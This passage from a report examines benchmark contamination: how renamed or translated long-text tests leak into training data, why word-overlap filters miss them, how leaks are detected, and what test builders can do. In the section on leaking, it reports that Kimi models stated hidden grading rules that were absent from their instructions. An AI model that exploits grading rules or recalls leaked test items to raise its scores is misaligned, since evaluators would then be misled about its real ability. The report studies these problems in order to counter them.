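LongScore can't replace the filter, because models can recall answers at any text length. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly by reading short texts and 50% by reading long ones has a LongScore of −37.5%. If it also recalls 40% of the answers, its scores rise to 88% and 70%, and its LongScore improves to about −20%, although it reads no better. The measure is also unreliable for weak models, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, since a small change in a low base score greatly changes the ratio.

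### What human readers can check

People are best at finding questions that the rewrite has broken. For *CLEAN-EVAL*, human reviewers found that 97% of the rewritten SST2 sentences still meant the same as the originals. Zhu and colleagues also had people compare the original and rewritten versions of each question. These reviewers judged the new wording simpler in up to 12% of the MMLU questions and 8% of the GSM8K problems, but saw no real change in difficulty.

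To measure difficulty, the builder should have readers answer the questions, with each reader seeing only one version, unlike in Jiang and Ferraro's check. The readers should not know the novel, because otherwise the rewrite will remove their recall as well as the model's.

Human results can't replace the unseen-text control. Opoku and Banahene point out that people's difficulty ratings don't limit how much a rewrite can change a particular model's accuracy. If a program spells a surname two ways, a reader may hardly notice, but a model searching 200,000 tokens for that surname may miss half the passages it needs.

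## How long does a rewritten test stay clean once it is published?

If a test builder publishes a renamed novel online with its questions and answers, developers may later collect it as training data. A model trained on it can learn, for example, that Helen Marsh hid the ring in the lighthouse on Heron Island. The model may then also do better on the original test, since the plot and most of the answers are the same.

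Nobody appears to have measured how long a rewritten long-text test takes to leak into training data. Sun and colleagues measured contamination resistance, but their models had trained on the original tests and not on the rewrites, so their results can't be used to estimate this. It is safest to assume that a rewrite is clean only for models whose training data ended before it was published. By that rule, the renamed novels in ∞Bench, which date from 2024 and were still used by researchers in November 2026, can no longer be assumed clean for recent models.

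### Training on a rewrite raises scores on the original

In the 2023 paper that the XL²Bench team followed, Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword or translate the questions of three well-known tests. They trained small open-weight models on the rewritten questions, then tested them on the originals. The table shows the percentage of the original questions they answered correctly.

| | Before training | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
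|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the language C) |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, so a much smaller model beat it without seeing any question in its original wording. However, the models trained on the reworded questions far more than they would after an accidental leak. On MMLU, they went through the reworded test 16 times.

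This is odd support for rewriting a benchmark. If a model trained on the test in Chinese does so well in English, one trained on it in English may also do well in Chinese. Yang and colleagues did not test that direction, but Sun and colleagues did, and found that translating MMLU into Chinese did not make it more resistant to contamination. The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues does show that software searching for the original wording can miss a rewrite, which could help someone hide a leak but does not help prevent one.

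How much training on a translated test raises scores on the English original depends on the language. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on three tests translated into seven languages, then tested them in English. They describe the gains on MMLU as a consistent 5 to 10%, but their table shows gains from 1.4 to 17.4 points. French, German, Italian and Spanish translations raised the scores by about 14 points on average, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones by about 4. This fits the earlier evidence that models transfer facts less easily between languages with different scripts.

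On MathQA, a set of maths problems whose answers are mostly numerals, Llama 3 8B rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%. Numerals survive translation unchanged. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 trained models did worse than before, which Yao and colleagues blame on poor translations. (Llama 3 8B had translated the tests.)

A more recent paper, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), varied how much of the test leaked. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad fine-tuned four small models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in Arabic. They used MMLU and XQuAD, a test in which the model receives a paragraph and copies the answer from it. The table gives accuracy on the English MMLU.

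| Share of Arabic test items | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

Every model's score rose each time more of the test was leaked, but leaking a tenth of it added less than a point for the two stronger models. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the models given more Arabic items also trained for longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Gemma initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing and may simply have learned to answer in the right format.

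XQuAD is closer to a test on a novel because it supplies the text. Three of the models gained between 11 and 24 points in word overlap with the reference answers, while Mistral fell from 30 to 11. The gains could equally come from recall or from practice in copying short answers from a paragraph. The researchers draw no general conclusion from XQuAD, so the effect of a leaked rewrite on reading tests remains largely unknown.

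### Filters that look for the wrong thing

Developers usually try to remove known tests from their training data. The common filters look for long runs of words that a training document shares with a test question. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a filter that looked for runs of ten words found none of the reworded or translated MMLU questions. It missed the reworded ones partly because the researchers had aimed for wordings it would miss. A Chinese translation would escape such a filter anyway, because it shares almost no runs of words with the English original.

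Their remedy was to have a program find the training items closest in meaning to each test question, then have GPT-4 judge whether any of them is the same question in other words. The method scored at least 0.94 on the rewritten MMLU questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In samples of three large public training collections, it found reworded versions of 8.5% to 18.9% of HumanEval's problems.

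In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) later searched much more data, including all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. By that generous definition, they found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems they took from the programming site Codeforces. They then ran on these duplicates the filters that several developers describe in their reports, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

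Some developers now use a language model to judge whether training samples match test questions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA removed 20,671 training samples that matched 1,808 questions from 22 of 30 benchmarks. Others still look for shared runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, uses runs of eight words and states that this will not find paraphrased or translated test items.

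This gap matters more now that developers make training text by rewriting other text. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. NVIDIA is releasing about 2.8 trillion tokens of machine-generated text in 22 Indian languages, mostly translated from English documents. Its main pipeline takes only documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens, so it excludes novels but could include a web page of questions and answers about a novel. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers another collection, machine-translated into 36 languages, and its developers did not remove test items from the released version. A rewritten test posted in English could therefore enter training data in dozens of languages without anybody intending it.

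There is some reassuring but weak evidence. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of the documents in an audit of reworded web text overlapped with a test. But the audit looked for shared 10-grams, which rewording removes.

### Signs that a model has seen a rewrite

Testers who can't inspect the training data have to check the model's answers for signs of a leak, which is difficult after translation. Yao and colleagues trained 42 models on translated tests, and the three existing detection methods they tried flagged only one of these models. The two methods that Abbas and colleagues tried also mostly failed. One measures whether the English wording is suspiciously predictable to the model, and on MMLU it did worse than chance for all four models.

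Yao and colleagues proposed a different check for multiple-choice tests. They replace the wrong options for each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the test easier for a model that understands the question, because most of the new options are irrelevant, but a model that has memorised correct answers recognises all four options, so recognition doesn't help it choose. On MMLU, the clean Llama 3 rose from 64% to 90%, while all seven versions trained on translations lost between 9 and 43 points.

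The check is less convincing on models whose training history is unknown. Yao and colleagues list Phi-2 as possibly contaminated with MMLU because its score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%. Both scores are about what a model would get by guessing, and a model that had memorised the test should score higher.

Abbas and colleagues instead measured agreement, meaning how often a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Gemma's agreement rose from 27% to 85% after training on all the Arabic items. Yet Gemma answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so most of its agreement must have been on wrong answers. A model that always picks option A would give the same answer in all three languages every time. Mistral gained the most on MMLU, but its agreement rose only from 24% to about 31%. The researchers present the measure as a diagnostic, not proof of a leak,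 which seems right.

A renamed novel is simpler to check because its new names can serve as markers. If a model that isn't shown the text answers that Helen Marsh hid the ring in the lighthouse on Heron Island, it has almost certainly trained on the rewrite, since no other text puts those names together. The builder can also run a name cloze on renamed passages. Unusual names work best, because a model may guess "Helen" by luck. As with any closed-book test, a model's failure to produce the names is much weaker evidence that it hasn't trained on the rewrite.

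### How much of the older tests has leaked

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, gives the most direct recent evidence that published tests end up in models' training data. The researchers gave each of four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test.

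The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, any answer options or passage, and the reference answer when none of these was in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
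| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| DROP (reading) | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

ERNIE copied a spelling mistake from one of HumanEval's problems. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The adjusted score may be too low, because ERNIE could have solved some of those items anyway, or too high, because the count of leaked items leaves out anything the model learned but did not reproduce.

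DROP is the only one of these four tests that supplies a passage, and a match required the model to reproduce that passage in full. The low rates may therefore partly reflect how much text the model had to write. The researchers point out that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data were clean.

Exact matching can be misleading for rewrites, as a revised test in the same study shows. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough checks and new reference solutions. Only 6.1% of it counted as leaked from ERNIE, compared with 96.3% of the original. But a model that reproduces the old solution to a HumanEval+ problem doesn't count as leaking it, even though that solution may well still pass.

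The evidence for acceleration is weaker than the title suggests. The four base models come from different companies, and the researchers measured each once, so the table shows differences between developers, not a trend. The comparison over time shows a large increase, but only between two versions of one model, Moonshot's Kimi. While solving 63 programming tasks, Kimi K3 stated a hidden grading rule that was not in its instructions on 1 task, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 6 and 34 out of 66.

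### What a builder can do about it

There are four main ways to keep a test useful after its first release, and each has a price.

| | Comparability | Labour | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rewrite for each evaluation | Editions may differ in difficulty | New substitutes and checks every time | Builder can publish each edition after use |
| Private rewrite | Good, since the text stays the same | One rewrite, but someone must run every test | Outsiders can't check the text |
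| New or unpublished text | Poor, since every text differs | New text and new questions | Limited by copyright or secrecy |
| Encoded text | Uncertain between types of model | New software and large files | Anyone can download it, nobody can read it |

Yang and colleagues called for fresh tests that evaluators use only once, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing tests continually. The second edition of a renamed novel should take less work than the first, because the builder already knows which names and phrases to replace and needs only new substitutes and another read-through. To compare scores between editions, the builder can run a few older models on both, as long as their developers still offer them.

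Each edition should also change the facts behind the answers, such as the ring's hiding place, because a model trained on the last edition could otherwise answer from memory. Even new questions may give inflated scores if they resemble the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen. When the training data contained only four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 examples, three models still gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half compared with models trained without duplicates. The researchers call this a natural rate, but they took it from programming tasks and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. On a set of logic puzzles, training on rewritten versions did not help.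 If every edition uses the same kind of question, some models will probably still get better at answering it without getting better at reading.

**Private rewrites.** Keeping only the replacement table secret protects very little. Anyone with the original novel and the published rewrite can line up the sentences and see that Clara Whitmore became Helen Marsh. The builder also has to keep the rewritten text private, which is hard when testing commercial models because the text goes to the developer's servers with every question.

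Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that a trusted third party can run the tests, but companies are often unwilling to hand over a model's weights. They add that this arrangement limits how often people can test and puts developers of open models at a disadvantage. Keeping the text secret also hides mistakes, and readers can see that Sherlock Holmes was renamed "Platform Beasts" only because Gupta published the renamed stories. Test makers could reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the text while the test is in use and the rest once it is retired.

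**New texts.** Using an unpublished novel is the only one of the four options that completely prevents recall of the original, because there is no original. It requires new questions, and the new novel's difficulty will differ from the last one's. Once the builder publishes it, later models can train on it, as with any other published text.

**Encoded texts.** Al-Lawati and colleagues argue for releasing tests in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. As a Transformer, the standard design for language models, reads a text, it stores a set of numbers for every token at every layer, called the KV cache. To write an answer, it needs this cache and one further set of numbers, but not the words themselves, which ordinary training requires. A test builder would run the questions through one model and publish the resulting numbers, with the answers in plain text. Developers of other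 models would convert the numbers into their own model's format.

The paper proposes this scheme but does not test it in full. For long texts, the size of the cache is an obstacle. The paper cites 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens with Llama 2 7B, so a novel of 250,000 tokens would need about 125 gigabytes. Compression could bring that below one gigabyte by discarding more than 99% of the cache, but discarding that much seems unsuitable for a test of whether a model noticed one sentence in a long novel.

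The scheme's security is also an open question. Researchers have reconstructed texts from the caches of some models, though this works much less well with the kind of attention most newer models use. A rewritten novel would be easier to reconstruct than a secret text, since most of its sentences are already public. A developer could also train a model to produce the published answers from the published numbers, so the scheme protects better against careless scraping than against deliberate cheating.

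It would also leave out some of the models that people most want to compare. Users of commercial models can send them text but not a cache, so only the companies could run the test on those models. The method does not work for designs other than the Transformer, such as Mamba. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models, which handle very long texts, combine the two.
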